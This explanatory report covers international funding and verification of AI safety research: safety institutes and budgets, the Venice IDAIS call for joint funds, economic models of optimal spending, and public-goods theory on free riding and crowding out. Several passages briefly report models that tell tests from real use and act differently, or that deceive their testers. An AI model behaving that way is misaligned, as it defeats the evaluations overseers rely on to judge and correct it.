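# International Coordination of Funding and Verification for AI Safety Work

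## What does it mean to fund and verify AI safety work internationally?

AI safety work consists of research on making artificial intelligence systems safe and the steps developers and governments take to put the results into practice. International funding means that states, philanthropists and companies in different countries share the cost of this work. International verification means checking whether the money bought what the funders wanted, and whether developers and governments that promised to act safely are doing so. The institutions are new. Governments set up the first public bodies for testing advanced AI in 2023, and the fullest proposal for joint funding dates from September 2024, when a group of mostly Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for a series of international research funds.

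### Research, implementation and who pays

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, sorts safety research into three areas. The first, risk assessment, measures what a system can do, what harm might follow, and how likely people are to lose control of it. The second is building trustworthy systems, from stating precisely what a system is for to testing that it works as specified. The third, control, covers monitoring systems already in use, intervening when needed, and making society better able to absorb failures.

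The branch of AI safety that newcomers most often meet is alignment. The British science ministry, DSIT, describes it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* as the effort to steer advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without harmful behaviour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes one such problem: some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. A team looking for a reliable way to detect this is doing safety research. The research produces knowledge, so if it succeeds, every developer that reads the paper can use the method.

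Implementation, by contrast, applies existing methods to a particular model. The same office reported that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with stronger safeguards, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies needed no new discoveries to do this, but it came at some cost to them, and they will have to do it again for each new model. Usually only the developer can do this work, since only the developer controls the model. A joint fund can therefore pay any competent laboratory in the world for research, but it needs the developer's consent to pay for implementation.

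Governments are one of three kinds of funder that support this work today. They do so largely through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models or fund research on their safety. The institutes' names vary and keep changing. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the British government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which FedScoop interpreted as a turn away from "safety" in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the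 US center for AI safety*.

Philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences pay for research outside both government and industry. AI companies employ safety researchers, and some also fund outside work. OpenAI put £5.6 million into a British-led research scheme called the Alignment Project. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, told Computer Weekly that it did so because no organisation working alone will solve the hardest problems, and the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions (*UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). The Paris Peace Forum (2026) judged that present funding for public-interest research on the misuse of AI in cyberspace falls short of the need.

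One reason to expect too little funding for AI safety research is that a published result is close to a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can keep others from using and that one party's use does not reduce. If a laboratory in Toronto publishes a method for catching deceptive models, a developer in Seoul can use it for free without leaving less of it for anyone else. But a government that expects to get the method anyway has a reason to let Canada pay for it, which economists call free riding. People dispute whether AI safety as a whole is a public good, since a developer can, for instance, exclude its rivals from a safety technique by keeping it secret.

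### Two kinds of verification

The word "verification" causes a good deal of confusion here, because people use it for two separate jobs. (Engineers have a further use for it, checking that a system works as specified, which is a branch of the research itself.)

In grant verification, the funder checks that the grantee did the funded work, that the work was additional (it would not have happened without the money), and that it achieved what the funder paid for. The Alignment Project, for example, awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. Suppose one of those teams promised a new way of monitoring AI systems. The funder can read the resulting paper, rerun the code and ask other specialists whether the method is any good. Additionality is harder to check, because the team might have done the same work on a different grant. Receipts and progress reports cannot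 settle that, so the funder has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, for instance by following up with the applicants it turned down.

Commitment verification means checking that a developer or a state keeps a safety commitment it has made. A recent safety commitment is the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, backed by six governments and ten AI companies, including France, Canada, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that nobody has yet made clear how the signatories will enforce these commitments, and that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. To check the shutdown promise, an outsider would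 have to know that a system had gone wrong, but the developer will often be the first to know and may prefer to keep quiet.

Checking a grantee's work requires different methods from checking whether a developer or state has kept a promise. A grantee normally wants to show its work. It publishes, it hopes for another grant, and its contract lets the funder ask questions and withhold the next payment. If the check fails, the funder has wasted some money. A developer has trade secrets and security to protect, and a state has military secrets, so neither will simply hand over a model for inspection. The checks also have to continue for as long as the promise lasts, and if they fail, the damage may fall on people who had no part in the agreement. Reading papers and auditing accounts is not enough here. The inspector needs a way to confirm a particular claim, such as that a company ran the tests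 it reported, without learning everything else about the model. Because some models behave differently when tested, even an inspector with full access could reach the wrong conclusion.

Who does the checking also matters. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?") that the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee that will assess compliance is to meet by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore choose and pay the auditors who examine them. Financial auditing works the same way but has legal backing, which the accord lacks.

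Funding and verification overlap in research on how to check commitments on AI. Good methods mostly do not exist yet, so somebody has to pay to develop them, and whoever pays will want to know that the grantees did the work.

### The Venice statement

That research is at the centre of the Venice proposal, which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, prominent computer scientists from Canada, China and the United States, began the series in October 2023. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the participants called for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance", as CHAI recorded in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they drew up red lines that AI development should never cross, such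 as systems copying or improving themselves without human involvement. The Venice meeting discussed how to enforce them. It was hosted by the Berggruen Institute and the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that because the risks of advanced AI are global, states must recognise AI safety as a global public good. It does not define the term, and its reasoning falls a little short of the economists' test for a public good. Everybody has a stake in preventing a harm that would reach everybody, but it doesn't follow that the means of prevention are free for all to use.

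The signatories then ask for three things. The first is a set of emergency preparedness agreements, in which national authorities would register models, report incidents and agree on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response fixed in advance). The second is a safety assurance framework, which would require developers to present a safety case before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by numbers, that the system is safe. The third is independent research on safety and verification, for which they want "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds".

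The funds would pay for basic safety research and for ways of checking claims without exposing secrets. The signatories expect these methods to develop in stages. Early ones would let a state confirm a developer's test results and check that the precautions in its safety case are in place. Later ones might let states check each other, including whether they have declared their large training runs. The signatories envision using independent audits, tamper-resistant logging software, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

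To keep the work independent, the signatories want researchers around the world to do it and "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" to fund it. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, gives credibility as a second reason for having many funders. Later events have given the argument some support. AP reported that by November 2026 the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. But a body with a single funder has little protection if that funder changes its mind. A fund with ten can survive the loss of one if their contributions are balanced, though the signatories set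 no limit on how much any one funder may contribute.

They also leave unclear a fairly basic question, whether a developer may help pay for the methods others will use to inspect it. Corporations are listed among those who should "enable" the funds, but not among the payers whose variety is supposed to secure independence.

The size of the funds is uncertain because the recommendations exist in two wordings. In the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the funds grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in *Noema Magazine*, printed the recommendations just after the meeting and gives the eventual target as "a third of AI research and development". For every $100 billion spent each year on AI research and development, a third is about $33 billion, while a reader could reasonably call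 $5 billion a significant fraction. Neither version sets a date for the funds to reach their full size or defines what counts as AI research and development.

The dialogues' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories of the Venice statement. Besides the four conveners, they include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, Kwok-Yan Lam. A few worked for developers, such as Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The signatories agreed across the Chinese–Western divide, and Tsinghua AIR carried the news in *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) under a headline calling AI safety a "global public good", but none of them could commit a national budget.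 Zhang, one of the conveners, has said that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements in forming their policies, though he named no particular policy in that remark.

The statement is only a sketch of a plan for spending money. The signatories give no amount for any payer and no formula for dividing the cost. They do not say who would run the funds, how many there would be, or who would choose the projects. Much of their text is about checking what developers claim, but they propose no way of checking what happens to the money. The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, did not fill these gaps. According to the organisers' summary, the three actions participants asked for did not include a fund. They were safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and systems with safety designed in from the start.

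### Forms that joint funding can take

The most obvious form of international funding is a common pot, where several funders pay into one scheme and one body chooses what to support. The Alignment Project comes close to this. It has more than £27 million from backers that include the Australian government's AI safety institute, philanthropic funders and companies, with OpenAI contributing about a fifth of the total. Applicants deal with one funder instead of many, but each contributor gives up some control over where its money goes, which parliaments in particular tend to dislike.

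States that don't want to pool their funding can coordinate their national programmes instead. Each keeps its own budget and institute, and they agree on shared methods or on who studies what. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, do part of this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice in testing AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Because no money crosses a border, such an arrangement is easy to join but does little to prevent free riding, since a member can use the shared methods and cut its own institute's budget the next year.

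The closest form of joint funding is a jointly owned laboratory. Its members pay for a single institution with its own staff and equipment, as European states do for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. This suits work that needs machines too expensive for any one member. Safety research on the largest models may come to fit that description because it needs so much compute (the computing power for training, running or testing AI systems). However, a joint laboratory is slow to set up, and governments tend to argue over where to put it. National laboratories can also be described in terms that make them sound joint. Britain's AI minister said that the country's planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab would be a "major new global institution", but its public funding is British.

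That laboratory is a better example of in-kind pooling, where contributors give goods or services instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. RAISE, a European Union scheme that supports the use of AI in science rather than AI safety, accepts a wider range of contributions: advanced models, computing capacity, software licences, data and training, according to The Brussels Times's *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Such contributions can matter more than cash, because even a researcher with a generous grant may be unable to examine the internals of an advanced model unless its developer agrees.

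The two companies' credits are hard to value, however. On paper, they exceed the £165 million of public money for the British laboratory and the biosecurity work around it. But each company values its credits at prices it sets itself, and honouring them may cost it much less. A credit also buys only that company's products, so it is of little use for studying a competitor's model. RAISE deals with part of the problem by requiring contributors to show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and by having the European Commission review the scheme every year.

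These forms can be combined. The Alignment Project, for example, already offers its grantees compute and mentoring along with money. The Venice signatories did not choose among the forms. Their "series" of funds reads most naturally as several common pots, but the text does not rule out a laboratory or a developer contributing its share in computing time.

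## How much is spent on AI safety work, and how much would be worth spending?

Publicly reported spending on AI safety work is roughly a quarter of a billion dollars a year. Economists' estimates of how much would be worth spending are mostly in the hundreds of billions. Even large errors in the spending figures would not close this gap, but doubts about whether money can reduce the risk might.

### What governments, donors and companies pay

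Britain has the best-documented budget. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. The government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave no period for spending it. The money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year if it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180 million for one year if it were all spent at once.

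The American testing centre, CAISI, has a much smaller budget than the British institute, but reports disagree on the amount. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), by policy researchers Lee and Hedlin, puts it at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a similar ratio of almost six to one.

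The reports probably disagree about British spending because they use different years of DSIT's plans. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million and £66 million is about $89 million. The disagreement about American spending is harder to settle. The $10 million figure may be out of date, since Curl (2024) already gave it two years earlier in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. Either sum looks small for the job. Lee and Hedlin point out that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

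The best worldwide figure for philanthropy comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who went through grant databases. He estimated that a little over $100 million went to reducing the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it wipes out humanity) in 2024, according to a New York Times column reprinted as DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025). It is safer to treat this as a total for grants than as global spending, as the column describes it, because grant databases don't record what companies pay their own safety staff and may miss government institutes. The figure also leaves out work on harms short of catastrophe.

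Companies tend to announce what they give to others. The biggest recent gift came in October 2026, when Nvidia promised British researchers compute worth $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in all, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. British cloud companies will supply it to recipients including the Oxford-led laboratory BOLD, the University College London-led project SOFAIR, and Imperial College London. The researchers will study the safety of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human prompting. Taken at face value, each year's compute is worth more than half the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget, and far more than the £5.6 million OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. Developers' spending on making their own models safe is the largest gap in the figures, and it could easily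 exceed all of these gifts.

The $80 million for the British institute, $15 million for the American one, $100 million in grants and $50 million from Nvidia add up to about $245 million a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 3,000 times the safety total. The comparison is rough, because the grants are from 2024 while the spending plans are for 2026, and because some of the data centres serve other purposes. But if the companies' own safety work made the true total ten times larger, the planned capital spending would still be about 300 times as large.

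### Why nobody has a reliable total

Companies have no common accounting rule for safety spending. One may count only its alignment researchers, while another also counts its security staff and the people who remove abusive content. Much safety work also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably count all or none of the cost as safety spending.

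Governments have the same problem. The trade association techUK counted more than £415 million for "AI security" in the British package of October 2026 (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). Only £120 million of that goes to the AI Security Institute. Most of the rest pays for detecting biological threats and defending computer networks, often with the help of AI, which is worthwhile but not the same as making AI safe. Another item in the package, £60 million for buying research from British companies, covers health care as well as AI security and assurance, and HM Treasury did not say how much is for each.

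Gifts of compute, like the credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory, may have a list price well above what they cost the donor, so Nvidia's $50 million a year and McAleese's $100 million are not directly comparable. Adding up the figures can also count the same money twice, because a company's contribution to a joint fund can appear again in the fund's own grants.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

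Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

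His model has one typical person, who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The risk comes only once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. Spending more lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to enjoy now. The best amount is the point at which another dollar would do equally well in either use. Jones writes the condition as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

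Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk itself, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption is v. For a rough answer, Jones uses numbers he considers cautious. He sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. With remaining life valued at $10 million and the average American's annual consumption at $56,000, v is about 180. Multiplying η, δ and v gives 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP a year would be worthwhile.

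This is only a first pass, since both η and δ change as spending rises. For a fuller answer, Jones assumes that the risk falls along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The amount spent is x, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of the risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and people care about their own lives but give no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

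Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
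| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

In the results for ξ, the best level of spending is lower than in the main case whether spending is more or less effective. There is less reason to spend money that works badly, and if it works very well, society can remove most of the danger cheaply and then stop spending.

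The best budget can also be zero. In the main case, Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of a year's GDP, then multiplies that by ξ and by the number of years of spending. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, and spending pays only if the result is above 1. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if the money works only a fifth as well, so in either case the best budget is zero.

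Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The claim in the DT Next column that at least 1% was justified in almost every scenario is therefore overstated. Actual spending is between zero and 1% of GDP, but the best level fell in that range in fewer than 2% of the runs, so on this model today's budgets are nearly always either far too small or not worth spending. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8%. The risk in his main case is low compared with the estimates in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, where the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

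The weakest part of Jones's estimate is ξ, the effectiveness of the spending. There is no evidence to narrow it down, so he draws it from anywhere between 0 and 0.99, and the 8.1% is an average over guesses. The figure also covers more than research, because his x can be anything that lowers the risk. In the pandemic it was mostly lost output, and for AI it would presumably include releasing systems more slowly. So the $300 billion that the column derives from Jones's 1% of GDP need not all go to laboratories.

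### Two other ways to set the amount

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to bring abundance but society gives up part of its consumption every year forever. Even using computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But their comparison assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, whereas in Jones's main case spending can remove at most half of it. Their estimate is therefore of the most society should pay for complete safety, which nobody can currently provide.

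In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published a study of a $10 billion national investment in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the study used break-even analysis to test whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In a break-even analysis, the analyst works out how much the money would have to achieve to cover its cost and leaves readers to judge whether that is likely.

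At Jones's value of $10 million per life, a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it saved 1,000 lives on average. For a country of about 340 million people, that means lowering the probability of extinction by about three in a million. If the risk is 1%, the programme would need to eliminate only about 1/3,400 of that risk. This calculation is an illustration and not RAND's own. A sceptic could still object that the programme might not reduce the risk at all.

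### Can the field absorb more money?

All these calculations assume that the money would make AI safer, but there may be too few researchers to use it well. Researchers take years to train, so a sudden increase in funding could mostly raise the salaries of those already in the field or go to weak projects.

In an online discussion titled *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a commenter replied to Jones's paper without having read it. (An "oom" is an order of magnitude, so the title means underfunded more than a thousandfold.) The commenter asked how much risk each dollar would remove, and worried that spending $100 billion a year would do harm. People in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse with badly planned projects. Jones models the effect of each dollar through ξ, but in his model spending can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged, so he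 doesn't address the possibility that spending increases it.

There is some evidence that people are not so scarce. One AI safety policy fellowship drew 3,700 applicants in 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied for policy work, and applying doesn't show that someone can do that job, let alone find out why a model deceives its testers. The advocacy group ARI cites the older example of the US National Institutes of Health, whose government-funded medical research it credits with raising innovation in biotechnology without driving out private investment. Biotechnology could draw on many established university departments, though, and AI safety has far fewer.

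Compute is the better reply to this objection, because a safety team can use more of it straight away, without waiting for new researchers to finish their doctorates. The strength of the objection also depends on the size and speed of the increase. It is a good reason not to spend $300 billion next year, but a much weaker reason not to double the roughly $245 million of spending that is visible now. Doubling that would cost less than 0.001% of American GDP.

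### What an international body would cost

Curl estimated what an international AI organisation would cost from the budgets of 20 existing international organisations. These range from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, to about $3 billion for the International Space Station. He also asked what might limit an AI organisation even if it were well funded.

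| Function | Cost a year | Obstacles besides money |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | AI's progress is hard to predict |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | States may not want to give up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The few countries that control AI hardware have little reason to hand over power |
| Managing large risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Different harms need different specialists |
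| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outbid it for staff and compute |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet |

These figures are orders of magnitude rather than estimates. Scientific assessment may cost close to the top of its range. The IPCC depends on volunteers and reports only every five to seven years, but AI changes faster, so an equivalent panel would have to report more often and pay its experts.

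Joint research on safety, however, may cost less than the table suggests. Curl's range covers a full "CERN for AI", which might train large models of its own. A body that studied only the risks could often test and adjust existing models instead, which takes much less compute. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was producing advanced research on about $30 million of compute a year. The Venice signatories' far larger target, a third in one version of the text, would exceed Curl's upper limit once the world spent more than $30 billion a year on AI research and development.

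## Why do states and donors pay too little for a shared benefit?

A government can agree that more AI safety work would be worth its cost and still pay for very little of it, because it bears the full cost of whatever it funds while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Economists worked out the consequences decades ago, mostly for military alliances. Their theory predicts fairly precisely how large the funding shortfall will be and who will pay for the work that does get funded, but real governments and donors depart from it in ways that matter for AI.

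### The best level of spending

A laptop is worth making if its user values it at more than it costs, but a public good benefits everyone at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Spending on a public good is at its best level when the last dollar produces exactly one dollar of benefit, added up across everyone who benefits. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public expenditure, though he traced the theory to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

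Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, all benefit from the same safety research. If together they spend G million dollars a year on it, the research is worth v × ln(G) million dollars to each state, where v is 40 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, about $28 million for A and $7 million for D. An extra dollar of spending is worth v/G dollars to a single state and 100/G dollars to the four combined. That combined benefit equals one dollar when G is 100, so the best total for the group is $100 million a year.

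Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, says this rule holds only if the taxes paying for the good do not distort the economy. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy $1.25, the best total in the example falls to $80 million. But the amount states choose to pay when acting separately falls in the same proportion, so the relative shortfall is unchanged.

### What separate choices produce

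If each state decides for itself, A spends until its own benefit from another dollar, 40/G, falls to one dollar, which happens when total spending reaches $40 million. B would have paid for $30 million of research on its own, but A has already funded more than that. Another dollar is now worth only 75 cents to B, 50 cents to C and 25 cents to D, so none of them pays anything, and total spending is $40 million instead of $100 million.

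The amounts that states would each spend if they had nobody to rely on can't be added up to predict what they will spend together, because whatever one state buys for itself, the others get as well. The economist Mancur Olson explained this in *A Theory of Groups and Organizations*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Collective Action*. In this example, the four states would separately spend $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, which happens to total exactly $100 million. But if they started with those amounts, another dollar would be worth 40 cents to A and less to the rest, so all of them would want to cut back until A was paying $40 million and the others nothing.

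Going from 40 to 100 would cost $60 million and bring the four states about $92 million in extra benefits. A won't pay for it alone, because its share of those benefits is only about $37 million. A already does worse than B under the existing arrangement. A's net benefit after paying is about $108 million, while B, which cares less about the research, gets about $111 million for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word.

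All four states could gain from a deal, but A is in a weak position to negotiate one. If A threatens to stop paying unless B contributes, B knows that A values the research most and would suffer most from carrying out the threat. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives this as a reason why small allies often have the stronger bargaining position.

Inequality creates a second difficulty. *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (Zeckhauser, 2015) illustrates it with farmers sharing a pasture. Four farmers with four sheep each can easily agree to keep three each. If one has a few ordinary sheep, another has twice as many, another has a larger breed and the last has an elephant, each will argue for a rule that suits their own animals, and the pasture is ruined while they argue. Zeckhauser had climate change in mind, but states also differ in their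 wealth, their exposure to AI risks and the size of their AI industries, so each can find a defensible principle under which another state should pay.

### Large groups, small groups and NATO

The shortfall is smaller when the member with the most at stake gets a larger share of the benefit. In the example, A gets 40% of the benefit and provides 40% of the best total. If four equal states shared the same benefits, with a v of 25 each, total spending would be $25 million. With ten equal states it would be $10 million, and with a hundred it would be $1 million, although the best total would be $100 million in every case. This illustrates Olson's main result that, other things equal, larger groups fall further short of the best level, and a group with one dominant member does better than a group of equals.

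Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures for 14 NATO countries to test the prediction about large members. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the group but spent 7.7%, partly because its army was fighting to keep Angola, whose benefits Portugal did not share with its allies. Zeckhauser later recalled that he and Olson had been asked for an argument to persuade the allies to pay more. Their superiors were disappointed to hear that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect.

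AI safety doesn't fit this pattern well, since the United States has a much larger economy than Britain but gives its testing centre a far smaller budget. The theory could still hold if v measures what a government believes is at stake, and Olson and Zeckhauser did allow for differences in geography and ideology. But then the size of an economy is a poor guide to who will pay. The budget comparison also leaves out whatever American companies spend on safety themselves.

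### When a donor's money disappears

Suppose a foundation outside the four states sees the shortfall and gives $10 million. A still wants a total of $40 million, so it cuts its own payment to $30 million. The total doesn't change, and the foundation has in effect given $10 million to A's treasury. If the foundation gave $60 million, A would pay nothing and the total would be $60 million, so the gift would add only $20 million to research funding.

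Economists call it crowding out when public spending on a shared benefit reduces private giving to it. The best-known version comes from a 1986 paper by Theodore Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian (BBV), whose main surprises are listed in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). In their model, if a government taxes the people who give to a public good and spends the money on the same good, their gifts fall by the full amount of the tax, so total spending on the good stays the same. Moving income from one giver to another doesn't change the total either. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) conclude that public spending raises the total only once it has driven private giving to zero.

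Complete crowding out needs strong assumptions, and the four-state example needs an even stronger one than the 1986 theorem. In the theorem, the new money comes from the same people whose gifts then fall. The foundation's money comes from outside, so it makes A richer by $10 million. A cuts its own payment by the full $10 million only because, under the formula used here, a richer state wants no more research than a poorer one. If states wanted more research as they grew richer, A would cut its payment by less, and B, C and D might pay something, because getting $40 million of research for free leaves them better off. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes such extreme free riding as a well-known consequence of this type of formula.

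The example also assumes that A cares only about the total, not its own part in it. But a government might want credit for funding a breakthrough, or the expertise gained by running a research programme. Economists call the satisfaction of giving "warm glow". Suppose A's own payment, g, brings it an extra benefit of 20 × ln(g). A would then pay $60 million without the foundation and about $54 million with it, so the foundation's $10 million would raise the total by a little under $4 million. Even that small increase depends on A valuing its own role half as highly as the research itself.

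A must also know about the gift and regard the foundation's projects as a perfect substitute for its own. Barbieri and Malueg show that when givers don't know one another's incomes, crowding out can be smaller or larger than one for one. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that the neutrality result does not hold if givers consider how their contributions affect the relative prices of private goods, which is more realistic for large states than for individual donors.

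*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports far less free riding than traditional theory predicts. This makes complete crowding out less likely in practice, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns how much people give, not how much they cut their giving when somebody else gives.

The Second World War offers a case from outside the laboratory. Britain could have reduced its own effort as the United States added more and more strength to the allied side between 1941 and 1944, but it maintained that effort and may even have increased it. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that a country in extreme danger may put everything it gains from its allies' help back into defence. One country in a total war is weak evidence for how a science ministry will react to a foundation's grant, and few governments yet treat AI as that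 kind of emergency.

A donor should therefore expect crowding out to offset some of its contribution, but the amount can't be determined from the theory. The risk is greatest when a foundation funds exactly what a government was about to fund, and smallest when it funds work that no government would have supported.

### Discoveries, adoption and the research base

The analysis so far assumes that a dollar has the same effect whoever spends it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that much changes when the benefit depends on the largest effort or on the smallest. Varian explains the difference with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total work or on the height of its lowest point. If a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, divides global public goods the same way, into aggregate efforts,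 weakest links and single best efforts.

Applied to the four states, the three rules give these results, in millions of dollars:

| Kind of good | The benefit depends on | Separate choices | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Total spending | A spends 40, the others nothing | 100 in total |
| Best-shot good | The largest single effort | One state spends 20, 30 or 40 | One state spends 100 |
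| Weakest-link good | The smallest effort | All four spend the same amount, from 0 to 10 | All four spend 25 |

For a best-shot good, separate choices can produce even less than for a sum. Suppose C already has a $20 million programme. A would like a $40 million one, but it can't add $20 million to C's. It would have to spend the full $40 million for about $28 million in extra benefit, so it relies on C's results instead. Varian treats best-shot goods as equivalent to sums, with the party that wants the good most paying for it, but in this example that party pays in only one of three stable outcomes.

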